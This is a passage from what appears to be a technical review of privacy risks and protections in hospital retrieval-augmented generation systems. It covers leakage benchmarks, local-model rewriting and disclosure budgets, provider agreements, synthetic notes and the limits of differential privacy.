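A hospital can test for membership inference by building a copy of its index that leaves out a random sample of patients. Testers then ask the same kinds of question about patients in the copy and patients left out of it, without knowing which are which. They should repeat the test with a whole letter, with a short summary, and with only the facts a colleague would know. The sample has to be large because a low rate of false alarms matters most, and if only 100 patients are left out, a single false alarm is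 already a rate of 1%. For a specialist clinic, the patients left out should be similar to those in the index, or testers may mistake a difference in diagnosis for evidence that a particular record is present.

### Sensitive details in ordinary answers

A clinician can learn too much about a patient without attacking the system. In their earlier review, Guan and colleagues found that research on privacy in healthcare RAG lacked both a standard way to evaluate protections and automated tools for doing so. Some of the same researchers have since built a test of contextual leakage, *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which measures how often a model repeats sensitive facts while answering a reasonable medical question.

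They started with patient summaries from published case reports and used language models to create each test case in three steps:

1. One model adds invented facts to the patient's story. The facts concern stigmatised behaviour such as drug use, mental health, social circumstances such as homelessness, or details that could help identify someone, such as a prominent relative.
2. A second model writes a question that is easier to answer well with those facts but does not ask for them.
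3. A third model writes a reference answer that uses the facts without stating them, and a marking scheme worth five points.

In one case, a man recovering from Covid-19 has untreated depression and lives in his car, where he cannot refrigerate his injections. The question is what to consider when planning his discharge. A good answer recommends safe storage for his medicines and a reliable support system. An answer that mentions the car or the depression counts as a leak.

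Two other models checked every case, and clinical reviewers, who were nurses and nursing research students, checked a fifth of them. This left 2,938 cases, of which the researchers used 738 for testing. They gave each model the patient's whole summary in three passages, so the test measures what the model does with a record after a successful search. They ran it with and without an instruction to protect the patient's privacy. Guan and colleagues count nine models but give results for eight:

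| Model | Answers with a leak, no instruction | Answers with a leak, privacy instruction | Usefulness out of 5, without and with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 54.6% | 4.89, 4.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 4.71, 4.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 93.2% | 4.14, 4.32 |
| Llama3-70B | 86.3% | 74.1% | 4.19, 4.06 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4.54, 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 4.72, 4.63 |
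| Med42-v2-70B (medical) | 89.2% | 83.6% | 4.54, 4.60 |
| Med42-v2-8B (medical) | 85.5% | 81.3% | 3.87, 3.71 |

An answer counts as leaking if it reveals at least one of the invented facts. Privacy instructions barely made answers less useful, but the drop in the leak rate ranged from 28 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to none for Qwen 3.6. The two medical models did no better than the general ones.

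The instructions worked best on the details most relevant to re-identification, such as a prominent relative or a rare place of residence. Leakage of these facts fell from 36% to 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 74% to 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 77% to 19% for Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions worked much less well on mental health facts, and Gemini 3 Flash still revealed 97% of them. This is a serious failure of confidentiality, but a condition as common as depression would rarely identify a patient by itself.

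### Fine-tuning, noise and shorter answers

Guan and colleagues also tried three stronger protections:

| Protection | Model | Answers with a leak, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | Med42-v2-8B | 85.5%, 50.5% | 3.87, 4.25 |
| Noise on every token | Med42-v2-8B | 85.5%, 31.3% | 3.87, 3.03 |
| 100-word limit, added to the privacy instruction | GPT-5-nano | 54.6%, 14.8% | 4.88, 4.53 |

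Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on 885 examples of good answers. It was the only one of the three methods that made answers both safer and more useful. But the 50.5% comes from the best of three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The other two gave 59.9% and 62.9%, and training on three-quarters of the examples gave 67.6%. Because results vary this much between versions, a hospital that fine-tunes a model has to test the version it will use.

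The noise method replaces many of the model's chosen tokens with other likely ones. If there are K candidates, the chance of keeping the model's choice is:

P(keep) = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

With the paper's example settings of 20 candidates and an epsilon (ε) of 1, the system keeps the model's choice only 12.5% of the time. This helps explain why usefulness fell by almost a point.

The guarantee also weakens as the answer gets longer, because the epsilons of all the tokens add up. An epsilon of 1 means that changing the protected data can change the probability of a given output by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. At an epsilon of 1 per token, a 100-token answer has a total epsilon of 100 and a factor of e^100, or about 10^43, which is so high a limit that it provides almost no protection. The guarantee also covers only the choice among the 20 candidates, which themselves depend on the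 patient's record. The lower leakage in the test is evidence that the method has some effect, but the mathematical limit adds little to that evidence.

The length limit takes the least effort to apply and gave the largest improvement for that effort. Giving GPT-5-nano three passages of the record instead of one raised usefulness from 4.30 to 4.88 and increased leakage only moderately. When the researchers relaxed the word limit to 300 and then 500 words, both leakage and usefulness rose. They conclude that leakage depends more on the length of the model's answer than on how much of the record it is given. They tested this on one model, which tends to write very long answers (averaging 652 words in a sample), so a limit may help less with a model that is already brief.

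Guan and colleagues suggest that brevity can substitute for HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, although that standard does not apply to properly de-identified records. A word limit also leaves the passages in the prompt unchanged, so a remote model provider still receives the same text.

### How far to trust the leakage figures

All of these leakage rates come from an automatic judge, a small language model trained to classify whether an answer implies a given fact. To check it, human raters read 350 answers from seven models. The judge flagged leaks in 63.7% of them, compared with 47.3% for the humans. It flagged 91% of the answers that the humans marked as leaking, but also many that they considered safe. For Qwen 3.6, it flagged 80% of the sampled answers, about twice the humans' 41%.

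For GPT-5-nano, however, the judge undercounted leaks, finding them in 28% of the sampled answers while humans found them in 41%. The judge processes long answers in pieces and can miss a fact that is clear only from several sentences together. One answer, for example, mentioned parole officers and programmes for people returning from incarceration without stating that the patient had been in prison.

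These errors affect the comparison between models. GPT-5-nano was clearly the safest in the sample by the judge's count, but by the human count it was about level with Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama3-70B and Qwen 3.6, which all had rates between 38% and 41%. The errors probably do not undermine the result for the length limit. If the judge misses more leaks in long answers than in short ones, it undercounted more before the limit, when the measured rate was 54.6%, and the improvement was larger than it appears.

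A more basic problem is that MedPriv-Bench counts repeated facts, not people identified. The researchers chose facts that would improve the answer, so a high rate of repetition is partly a result of the design. Nobody tried to work out who the patients were, and the sensitive facts were invented. Revealing a common mental illness counts the same as revealing that the patient's wife runs the regional hospital, although the second could identify him immediately.

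Some of the "leaks" are also things a clinician should know. A nurse arranging a patient's discharge needs to know that he has nowhere to keep his injections cold, and an answer that mentions only "medication storage" could lead to a missed dose. But a clinician who retrieves the 47-year-old woman's record to help treat another patient needs to know how she responded to a drug, and seldom where she lives or who her relatives are. MedPriv-Bench does not distinguish between using a record to treat the patient it describes and using it to treat someone else.

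A hospital can adapt the method by adding synthetic patients with invented facts to a test copy of its index, then asking questions that clinicians really ask. It should list the details in each answer and count how many patients in the real index fit them, rather than treating every repeated fact as equally bad. Human reviewers should read a sample of the answers, including the longest ones, and decide whether the person asking needed each detail. Because MedPriv-Bench uses single questions, the hospital should also combine details from several answers about the same patient before counting matches.

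## Limiting what is sent to an outside model

A hospital that wants a stronger model than it can run itself has to decide how much an outside provider will see. It has four main options:

- Keep everything local and accept the limits of the local model. No patient data reaches a provider.
- Send the scrubbed record. This is the simplest way to use a stronger model, which then sees every clinical detail that de-identification left in, but so does the provider.
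- Have a local model rewrite each message before it leaves. This can remove details that a redaction tool would keep, but it can also lose or distort clinical facts.
- Have a local model handle the case and decide what to ask the remote one. This can disclose the least, but the hospital has to train and test the local model.

### What local models can already do

Whether a hospital should send any records to an outside model depends on how much better that model does the hospital's own tasks than an open-weight model, which the hospital can download and run itself. In *Who labels best?*, open-weight models extracted findings from CT reports about as well as versions of GPT-4. Both reached an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.98. But in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, open-weight models did worse than GPT-5.3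 Chat at recognising which findings a radiology report rules out.

Local models also differ widely in the hardware they need. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, Llama 3.3 70B ran on one data-centre graphics processor, while the larger Qwen3-235B used four of a newer type. A smaller model may be enough if the hospital adapts it to the task. The review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* describes several studies in which small models, once adapted, performed nearly as well as or better than larger proprietary ones.

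### Rewriting one message at a time

The best-known rewriting method is *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024). A local model turns the user's request into a more general prompt, a remote model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original request. For example, a job application that names the company becomes a request for a formal email to a human resources department.

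Li and colleagues tested this on 237 real requests to chatbots, mostly about job applications, finance and emails. A model judged whether each final answer was at least as good as the one the user had originally received:

| What the remote model received | Answers judged at least as good | Personal details revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| The request with personal details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
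| A prompt rewritten by the local model | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Nothing (local model alone) | 81.5% | 0% |

Rewriting preserved quality much better than blanking out details, but it beat the local model alone by only four percentage points. It also sometimes failed, as when a user wanted an email rewritten and the local model produced a question about cheap ways to travel. The test covered single requests and explicit personal details. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions are also private but harder to extract.

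A hospital still needs a capable local model to do the rewriting. *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running on 24 graphics processors, to redact and reword medical consultations before testing commercial models on them.

### Training a local model to decide what to disclose

Rewriting treats each message separately, so it can miss details that identify a patient only when combined. *PrivMeSA*, from September 2026, trains a local model on everything it sends during an emergency visit. Each training case replays a real visit from MIMIC-IV's emergency-department data. The local model acts as the doctor and answers up to three questions: whether the patient went home, what the main diagnosis was and, for admitted patients, whether the hospital recorded a procedure.

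When the local model needs help, it drafts a question for one of three remote specialists, which are copies of GPT-5.6 Luna with different instructions. The specialists cannot see the record, but each may ask for one more fact before answering. The researchers told two of the specialists to ask about personal background, such as the patient's employer or household. Because MIMIC-IV is de-identified, the researchers also added an invented name, job, employer, address and next of kin to each record.

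After the visit, another model plays the attacker and fills in a short form with details from the messages, and software counts how many of the database's 205,504 patients fit. To measure what several visits reveal together, it counts the patients who match every one:

k(linked) = |C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C_T|

Here C₁ is the set of patients who fit the messages about the first visit, C₂ is the set for the second, and so on up to the last visit, T. If one visit's messages fit 3,000 patients and another's fit 2,000, the two sets might have only eight patients in common.

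Training rewards the model for three things:

reward = accuracy + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and discretion is the share of invented personal details withheld. Anonymity for a single visit is based on log k / log 205,504, where k is the match count, so each tenfold increase in k adds the same amount. The anonymity measure gives equal weight to what the specialists learned together and what the best-informed specialist learned alone. The local model attempts each training visit eight times, and training makes the choices in its above-average attempts more likely.

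The reward favours accuracy over privacy. Raising the match count from 10 to 10,000 adds about 0.23 to the reward, while getting one more of three questions right adds 0.33, so the model could increase its reward by revealing more to answer correctly. In a shorter training run, though, it was about as accurate with the privacy terms (0.502) as without them (0.499), so it seems that revealing more would have helped little.

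The system also reuses advice. After a visit, a local model turns each specialist's reply into a general lesson that leaves out the patient's details. One such lesson is that uncomplicated constipation with normal electrolytes typically leads to no recorded operative procedure. When the local model next drafts a question, the system searches these lessons, and the model can use one that fits instead of sending a message. In a run of 897 visits that started with no lessons, this cut messages to the specialists by 15%, from 7.02 to 5.98 per visit, without reducing accuracy.

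### Results on emergency visits

The main test used 100 patients who were not in the training data, each with three to ten visits. The researchers compared PrivMeSA with an untrained local model given privacy instructions and with the same model using PAPILLON's rewriting. They counted a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people in the database matched.

| Local model | Method | Accuracy | Visits in which it sent a personal detail | Patients narrowed to ten or fewer, visits linked |
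|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Privacy instructions | 0.564 | 94.3% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PAPILLON | 0.526 | 21.2% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 0.592 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Training, but no remote help | 0.562 | none sent | none sent |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Privacy instructions | 0.425 | 98.0% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PAPILLON | 0.420 | 79.9% | 91% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 0.583 | 0.2% | 0% |

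GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.623 when it handled the cases itself with the full records, so PrivMeSA with Gemma came within about three percentage points of that score. PAPILLON protected most patients when run with Gemma but very few with the weaker Granite model. A hospital that uses rewriting should therefore test it with the local model it plans to run.

Most of PrivMeSA's advantage came from training. With the same design but an untrained Gemma, 90% of patients were re-identifiable after linking. PAPILLON had no comparable training, and its prompts came from everyday requests, so the table does not show how well rewriting could work with a model trained to do it for medicine.

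Remote help improved answers to some questions but not others. On diagnosis, PrivMeSA with Gemma scored 0.380, compared with 0.305 for the trained model working alone. On whether the patient went home, the trained model alone scored slightly higher than PrivMeSA with Gemma (0.713 against 0.692) and almost matched GPT-5.6 Luna (0.715). A hospital could use this kind of comparison to decide which questions are worth sending to an outside model.

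### Why zero re-identifiable patients is not zero risk

With only 100 test patients, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also left out visits in which the attacker misread a detail, because the details then didn't match the patient's record. A real attacker might notice the mistake and try again without that detail.

The attacker's form also had no place for past illnesses, medications or test results, and it ignored anything the attacker would have to infer. It ignored age ranges too, even though the local model had instructions to send them. In PrivMeSA's test with Gemma, the median patient still had 3,588 matches after linking. If the messages also mentioned a past illness that affects 1 in 500 people, about seven of those matches would remain.

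In another respect, the test was stricter than reality because it assumed that the provider could compare the messages with a database of every patient's vital signs and complaints. No provider is known to hold such a database.

The results also depend on how the model was trained. When the specialists did not ask for personal background during training but did ask for it in the test, 81% of patients became re-identifiable. In a separate, shorter run with one remote consultant, the model never sent any of the invented personal details, but 61% of patients were still re-identifiable after linking, a risk that a hospital checking only for names, jobs and addresses would have missed.

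Rewarding the model directly for the number of people who could match the patient made re-identification more likely, with 96% of patients re-identifiable. Early in training, almost every attempt narrowed the patient to one person, so the attempts earned nearly the same anonymity score and the model had little to learn from.

PrivMeSA protects the patient the doctor is treating. The fictional hospital's assistant also retrieves past patients' records, a use the study did not test. A local model could read those records and send the remote model a general question, such as which treatments remain when a certain drug has failed. The hospital would then have to count matches for each past patient whose details appear in the question, as well as for the current patient.

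### Making details less specific

The local model can often send a vaguer version of a detail instead of withholding it. In one test visit, an 81-year-old woman came in short of breath. With privacy instructions alone, the local model described her in enough detail that only two patients in the database matched. PrivMeSA called her an older adult and withheld her work history. It answered both questions correctly, and 22,799 patients still matched.

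Some clinical questions do depend on the exact detail:

| Detail in the record | What to send instead | Questions this can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Age 47 | 40 to 59 | Risk scores and screening rules with age limits; in children, drug doses |
| Two admission dates | "Readmitted within six months" | Infections after surgery, drug reactions, pregnancy |
| Home town | The region, or a relevant exposure such as ticks | Local outbreaks and environmental causes |
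| Stonemason at a named firm | "Long exposure to silica dust" | Work-related illness that nobody has suspected yet |
| Blood pressure 82/50 | "Low blood pressure" | Drug doses, severity scores and changes over time |

Replacing a patient's job with the relevant exposure works only if someone already knows which exposure matters. Age needs particular care. Aghakasiri and colleagues treated any change to a patient's age as clinically meaningful when they checked de-identified text. If the answer depends on an exact value, that part of the work is better done locally. For instance, the remote model can supply a dosing formula, and the hospital's own software can fill in the patient's weight and age.

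A rare diagnosis is the hardest detail to generalise because the question is often about it. The 47-year-old woman's condition, sex and five-year age band match about 15 patients. A 20-year band would match about 58 if patients are spread evenly across those ages, so the local model could name the condition and give only the wider age band. If only five patients had the condition, no age band would be wide enough, because at most five patients would match.

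The local model should also use the same vague version of a detail every time. If one message describes a patient as "over 45" and another describes the same patient as "under 50", the provider can combine them to learn that the patient is between 45 and 50.

### A running budget for each patient

A hospital can keep a local list of every detail it has sent about each patient. Before a new message is sent, software adds the new details to the list and counts the patients who fit all of them. If the count is below the hospital's minimum, the software makes a detail vaguer, removes it, or keeps the question on the hospital's own systems.

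Suppose the minimum is 11 matching patients, and the hospital has already sent the woman's sex, five-year age band and condition, which fit about 15. The next message would add the quarter of her second admission, leaving one or two. Giving only the year would leave about six, which is still too few, so the software would remove the date. The list of details already sent should carry over between conversations, because the provider may have kept the earlier messages.

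Published systems mostly use points instead of match counts. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a remote model abstract descriptions of local files and adds points to a file's total for each field it reveals, such as 0.5 for the file's type and 3 for its relationship to another file. Once a file reaches its limit, the system reveals nothing more about it. Over a session of 58 non-medical tasks, this lowered the average quality of the remote model's plans only from 0.773 to 0.767, but on coding tasks, which used the same files repeatedly, quality fell from 0.753 to 0.520. A hospital could expect quality to fall in the same way for patients with long or complicated illnesses, whose records clinicians consult most often.

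*CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) scores the kinds of personal detail in a conversation and adds points when several kinds appear together. When the score passes a limit, the system replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones. By then, it has already sent most of the earlier messages with the real details. The score also treats influenza and a very rare disease alike, since both are medical conditions. Panjwani tested the system on four invented conversations, only one of them about healthcare.

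Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, added an estimated match count to the goals used to tune PAPILLON's prompts. The count came from a simplified version of BRANCH, a method in which a language model estimates how many people fit a description. The share of personal details revealed fell from 29% to 11% with Llama-3.2-3B as the local model, but rose from 25% to 36% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 67% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The tuning did not directly penalise revealing these details.

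The estimated match counts hardly changed, and most of the average scores were around 95 out of 100. An average like that can hide serious failures, because it could mean either that every request fits about 150 million people or that one request in 20 fits a single person and the rest fit everyone. Li, Yu and Hirschberg also warn that they did not check the estimates against real population statistics.

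The budget has to cover everything the provider receives, which can be more than the visible question and answer. In some systems, a small local model drafts the next few words and a remote model accepts or rejects them. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, tested such a system by hiding a six-digit code in a private document. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the local model sent all of it to the remote model in rejected drafts. A hospital should check its log of outgoing traffic as well as the answers.

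Yuan and colleagues propose a design that sends a remote model only the user's approved question and the answer so far. It also sets a mathematical limit on what the answer reveals, measured in nats, a unit of information. On maths problems, limits of 16 nats or less gave little improvement over a remote model that could not see the private numbers. Picking out one patient from 200,000 takes about 12 nats, so even a limit too strict to be useful on those problems would not rule out identification. The limits also add up when the system gives several answers about the same patient.

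### What the provider may keep

A contract can limit what the model provider does with the details that still reach it. It should state how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, whether its staff can read them, whether it trains models on them, and which subcontractors receive them. In the United States, HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with a company that handles identifiable patient information for it. The clinician's question can fall under this rule even when the retrieved records do not.

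Institutions have different rules. Columbia University's *Attestation Language* permits staff to use protected health information with AI tools on an approved list, while users of Mount Sinai's ChatGPT service must agree not to send any. *Influence of structured output constraints*, a study of radiology requests, describes sending such information to commercial models as nearly impossible in practice, especially for EU institutions, because providers do not offer the necessary agreements at scale.

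PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC data, has a data use agreement that prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including through online model services. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends local models. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it keeps no data, and should verify that it does not train on the data or let people review it. PhysioNet warns that even services that promise "zero data retention" may keep some data through internal logging or caching, and tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify.

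These rules are stricter than the earlier ones. In *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), PhysioNet suggested specific services, including Microsoft Azure with human review turned off. PrivMeSA used that arrangement, but its ethics statement does not mention retention. The 2025 rules do not endorse any service, and PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) lists no newer guidance on language models up to late November.

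A hospital that builds a prototype on MIMIC must follow these rules, which are also a sensible checklist for its own records. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) also recommends treating anything derived from the data as sensitive. The same caution makes sense for a store of lessons like PrivMeSA's, since a lesson about a very rare illness may describe the only patient who had it. The hospital should review such lessons before reusing them and apply the same access rules to the store as to the notes.

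## Protecting the store with synthetic records, differential privacy and access limits

A hospital's own index still holds the notes of 200,000 patients, however little the hospital sends to an outside model. The hospital can replace those notes with synthetic ones, use differential privacy to limit how much any one record affects what the system releases, or restrict who can search the index. Synthetic notes and differential privacy work best for common conditions, but clinicians need similar-patient search most for rare ones. Access limits leave the records unchanged, but a user who gets past them can read every record.

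### Writing synthetic notes from real ones

A synthetic note is meant to describe a patient who doesn't exist. A hospital can train a model on its notes to write new ones, or give an existing model a real note and ask for a similar one. Chuang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models Through a Critical Assessment*, tried the second approach on 9,817 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, after filling the gaps left by de-identification with made-up names, dates and places. They gave the models the whole note, the note without its numbers and symbols, or only a list of its key phrases.

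Giving the model only key phrases instead of whole notes greatly reduced leakage of the inserted identifiers. When Mistral 7B, a small model, was given whole notes, 87% of its synthetic notes contained dates from the inserted identifiers and 85% contained places. With key phrases alone, the figures were 0.02% and 30%. The places were in the key phrases, so a filter could remove most of them.

The synthetic notes were also fairly useful for one task, training software to assign diagnosis codes. The software scored about 0.75 when trained on real notes, about 0.71 when trained on the key-phrase notes, and up to 0.749 when trained on the notes stripped of numbers. But the task covered only eight common diagnoses, so it shows little about whether a clinician could learn anything from an individual case.

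The privacy test counted identifiers but did not check whether someone could recognise a patient. Each synthetic note came from one real note, and the key phrases for the 47-year-old woman in the example would include her condition, complications and treatment. Her colleague could still recognise her from a synthetic note that changed her name and town.

### Testing whether a synthetic note copies someone

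A model trained on thousands of notes can also memorise some of them. The usual check measures how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one, and whether synthetic records are closer to the patients used in training than to similar patients left out. Averaging these distances can hide memorised notes, because if ten of 10,000 synthetic notes are near-copies of real notes, the average will hardly change.

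Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, propose a more direct test. They attach a random marker to each patient's record before training, then check whether the model can produce the right marker for that patient. A model might correctly predict a patient's drug from the diagnosis using general medical patterns, but it can only reproduce a random marker by memorising it. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients systematically recovered the markers. This shows that the test can detect memorisation, but not how often a normally trained model memorises patients.

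*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that most tests of clinical language models assume an attacker who already holds part of the note. A colleague may instead know only a few facts about a patient, so a hospital should also count how many real patients fit each synthetic note and have testers with a colleague's knowledge look for people they know. Rewriting notes is not enough on its own, because an attacker may still be able to tell from synthetic text whose records went into it, according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026).

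### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy replaces these checks with a guarantee about the process. Take two versions of an index, D and D′, that differ by one record. A system M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the chance of any output to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The system achieves this by making some of its choices at random.

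Take again the relative who thinks there is a 1% chance that someone attends an HIV clinic, and suppose the clinic's system has a δ of zero. Epsilon limits how far any output can raise that estimate:

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest the estimate can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

An epsilon of 10 therefore guarantees very little, yet three of the five private RAG systems reviewed in Zhang's *From One Query to Many* (2026) use it as their main setting. Zhang found no justification for the value based on real use, and suggests that it reflects where the methods start to become useful.

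Differential privacy sets an upper limit on how well an attack can work, and published attacks fall well below it. At an epsilon of 10, membership inference attacks on two of the systems had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.53, about the same as guessing. But the same attacks reached only 0.61 to 0.66 with no protection, so stronger attacks might do better.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the allowance δ. Although no sensible system works this way, a δ of 0.001 would permit one that publishes each record in full with a probability of one in 1,000. In an index with one record for each of 200,000 patients, this would expose about 200 people.

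### When one patient has many notes

All five systems in Zhang's review protect one document at a time. If the 47-year-old woman has 20 notes, each with an epsilon of 10, the general limit for her as a person is 20 × 10 = 200, which offers no meaningful protection. The δ allowance grows even faster: if each note has an epsilon of 10 and a δ of 0.0001, two notes push the combined δ above 1, where the formula no longer limits anything.

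A hospital could merge each patient's notes into a single document before applying the method. The guarantee would then cover each patient, but the search would have to compare whole medical histories rather than passages. The hospital could also cap the number of notes it takes from each patient.

A differential privacy guarantee for whole notes doesn't necessarily stop single words from reappearing. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1,304 clinical notes and had them write new notes from the real notes' key phrases. With an epsilon of 1, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced identifiers from an average of 27 notes, compared with 29 without differential privacy. The older GPT-2 Large reproduced identifiers from an average of 15 notes with the same epsilon and 49 without differential privacy.

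One leak was the name of a patient's employer. The real note mentioned "Alaska Air", the key phrases included "Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it may have guessed. The key phrases came straight from the private notes, without added noise, so the trained model's differential privacy guarantee did not cover the finished text. When the researchers stopped filtering identifiers out of the key phrases, the count for Llama 3.1 rose from 27 notes to 293. They did not test whether the synthetic notes were clinically useful.

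### How the loss adds up over questions

If a system adds fresh noise to every answer, the epsilons of the answers add up, as those of single tokens do. This simplest rule is called basic composition:

ε(total) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

Twenty questions at an epsilon of 0.5 each give a total epsilon of at most 20 × 0.5 = 10. If those limits apply to single notes, the limit for a patient with 20 notes is 200. The total has to include questions from every clinician, because users can compare answers.

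Tighter formulas for the total epsilon help only when the epsilon per answer is small. For 100 answers at an epsilon of 1 each, Zhang gives a best possible total of about 84 instead of 100, with a tiny δ. At an epsilon of 3 or more per answer, the reduction almost disappears.

Another approach, described in *Private-RAG* (2025), gives each record its own privacy budget and stops using the record once that budget runs out. This caps the total privacy loss, however many questions people ask. In the strictest version, each record can contribute to only one question. According to Zhang's calculations, a record relevant to one question in 100 has an even chance of being retired after about 70 questions. For a record relevant to one question in four, the figure is fewer than three.

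This suits a collection in which every question concerns something different. In a hospital, the first clinician to ask about the woman's condition could use up the privacy budget of every record that mentions it, leaving no records for the next clinician. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) tests a way to draw on the budget only when needed, using 100 patient questions and about 115,000 medical dialogues. Some of the methods it compared ran out of budget before producing an answer.

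Adding noise to the answers also cannot protect records that the interface displays, as MED-COPILOT's interface does. Zhang proves that no value of epsilon can give a differential privacy guarantee in this case, because a real record can appear on screen only if it is in the index.

### Building a private synthetic index

A hospital can avoid these limits by using the privacy budget once, to build a synthetic index, and then searching only that index. Later questions use no more of the budget, as long as the system never goes back to the original notes. *ScoreShield* (2026) also distinguishes between adding noise during each answer and making a collection private once.

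The best-documented method of this kind is DP-SynRAG, from Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. It works in five steps:

1. A language model picks a few keywords from each document. Software counts them across the collection, adds random noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
2. Each keyword defines a group of documents that contain it. A document can join only a limited number of groups, and the less frequent of the chosen keywords get first pick.
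3. Software computes a noisy average of the embeddings in each group and drops documents that are far from it.
4. The model rewrites all the documents in a group as one text. For every next token, it scores the options separately for each document. Software caps the scores, adds them up and draws a token at random, favouring high totals. The cap keeps any one document from having much influence.
5. The model discards synthetic texts that contain nothing useful for the task.

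The privacy loss from the first step counts once, while the losses from the next steps are multiplied by the number of groups a document may join. Longer synthetic texts also increase the privacy loss.

Mori and colleagues tested this on invented medical records covering 100 fictitious diseases, so that no model could know the answers from its training. The system had to name the right disease from a patient's symptoms. These are the ranges for three small models:

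| Method | Correct answers | Total epsilon after 1,000 questions | Patients' full names revealed by 100 direct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0% | 0 | not tested |
| Ordinary RAG | 85–87% | no limit | 81–90 |
| Noise in each answer | 49–67% | about 10,000 | 0–2 |
| DP-SynRAG | 61–67% | 10 | 0.25–1.25 |

DP-SynRAG, which generates private synthetic text, was at least as accurate as systems that add noise to each answer, with a total epsilon a thousand times smaller. Two earlier synthetic-text methods scored 0% because they captured only the collection's general features and lost the disease names. When Mori and colleagues fixed the total epsilon at 20 for a system that adds noise to each answer, it failed completely by the time it had to answer 20 questions.

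These results are encouraging for common conditions, but real notes are longer and messier than the invented records. Hospitals also add notes every day, and if a hospital rebuilt the index monthly at an epsilon of 10, a patient whose record went into all 12 versions would have a yearly epsilon limit of 120. Each passage from the index blends many patients, so the interface must not present it as a real case.

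### Why rare conditions are hardest to protect

DP-SynRAG was more accurate for diseases that more documents mentioned. With the model Phi-4-mini, its accuracy was 79% for diseases with more than 150 documents, 26% for those with 30 to 60, and 0.7% for those with 30 or fewer. Adding noise to each answer instead gave 0% accuracy for the rarest group.

Differential privacy lets answers reflect more about common conditions than rare ones, because the limit on how much a group's records can affect an answer loosens as the group grows. At an epsilon of 0.1 per patient, removing all 400 patients with the woman's condition could change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to e^40, which is practically no limit. Removing only the 15 women in her age band could change it by a factor of at most e^1.5, or about 4.5. The system can therefore learn a good deal about the condition in general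 but not much about women like her.

Mori and colleagues consider the failure on rare diseases reasonable and unavoidable, since reliable answers would reveal that a patient with the disease exists. They are right when epsilon is small. At an epsilon of 10, differential privacy permits a system to reveal much more about one record, so some of the failure probably comes from this method's need for many similar documents. A better method might recover the rare cases, but only by revealing more about individual patients, which the weak guarantee at this epsilon allows.

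A hospital could keep records of common conditions in a private synthetic index and put records of rare conditions behind stricter access rules. Clinicians could then still consult the rare cases, which matter most, but fewer people would be able to read them.

### Noise on every word of Dutch notes

Differential privacy can also alter the notes themselves, word by word. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary de-identification on 102 intensive-care notes. The study tested a name-finding tool, a language model, noise alone, and noise added after either the tool or the model. One noise method randomly shifts each word's embedding and substitutes the word nearest to the result. The other, RANTEXT, draws a replacement from a random list of similar words.

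To measure usefulness, they trained classifiers on the altered notes and tested them on the originals. The first task was to tell drugs from disorders, and the second was to recognise whether a drug had caused a disorder or was prescribed for it:

| Notes used for training | Drugs and disorders | Relations between them |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Identifiers removed by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
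| Noise alone, best result | 0.48 | 0.32 |
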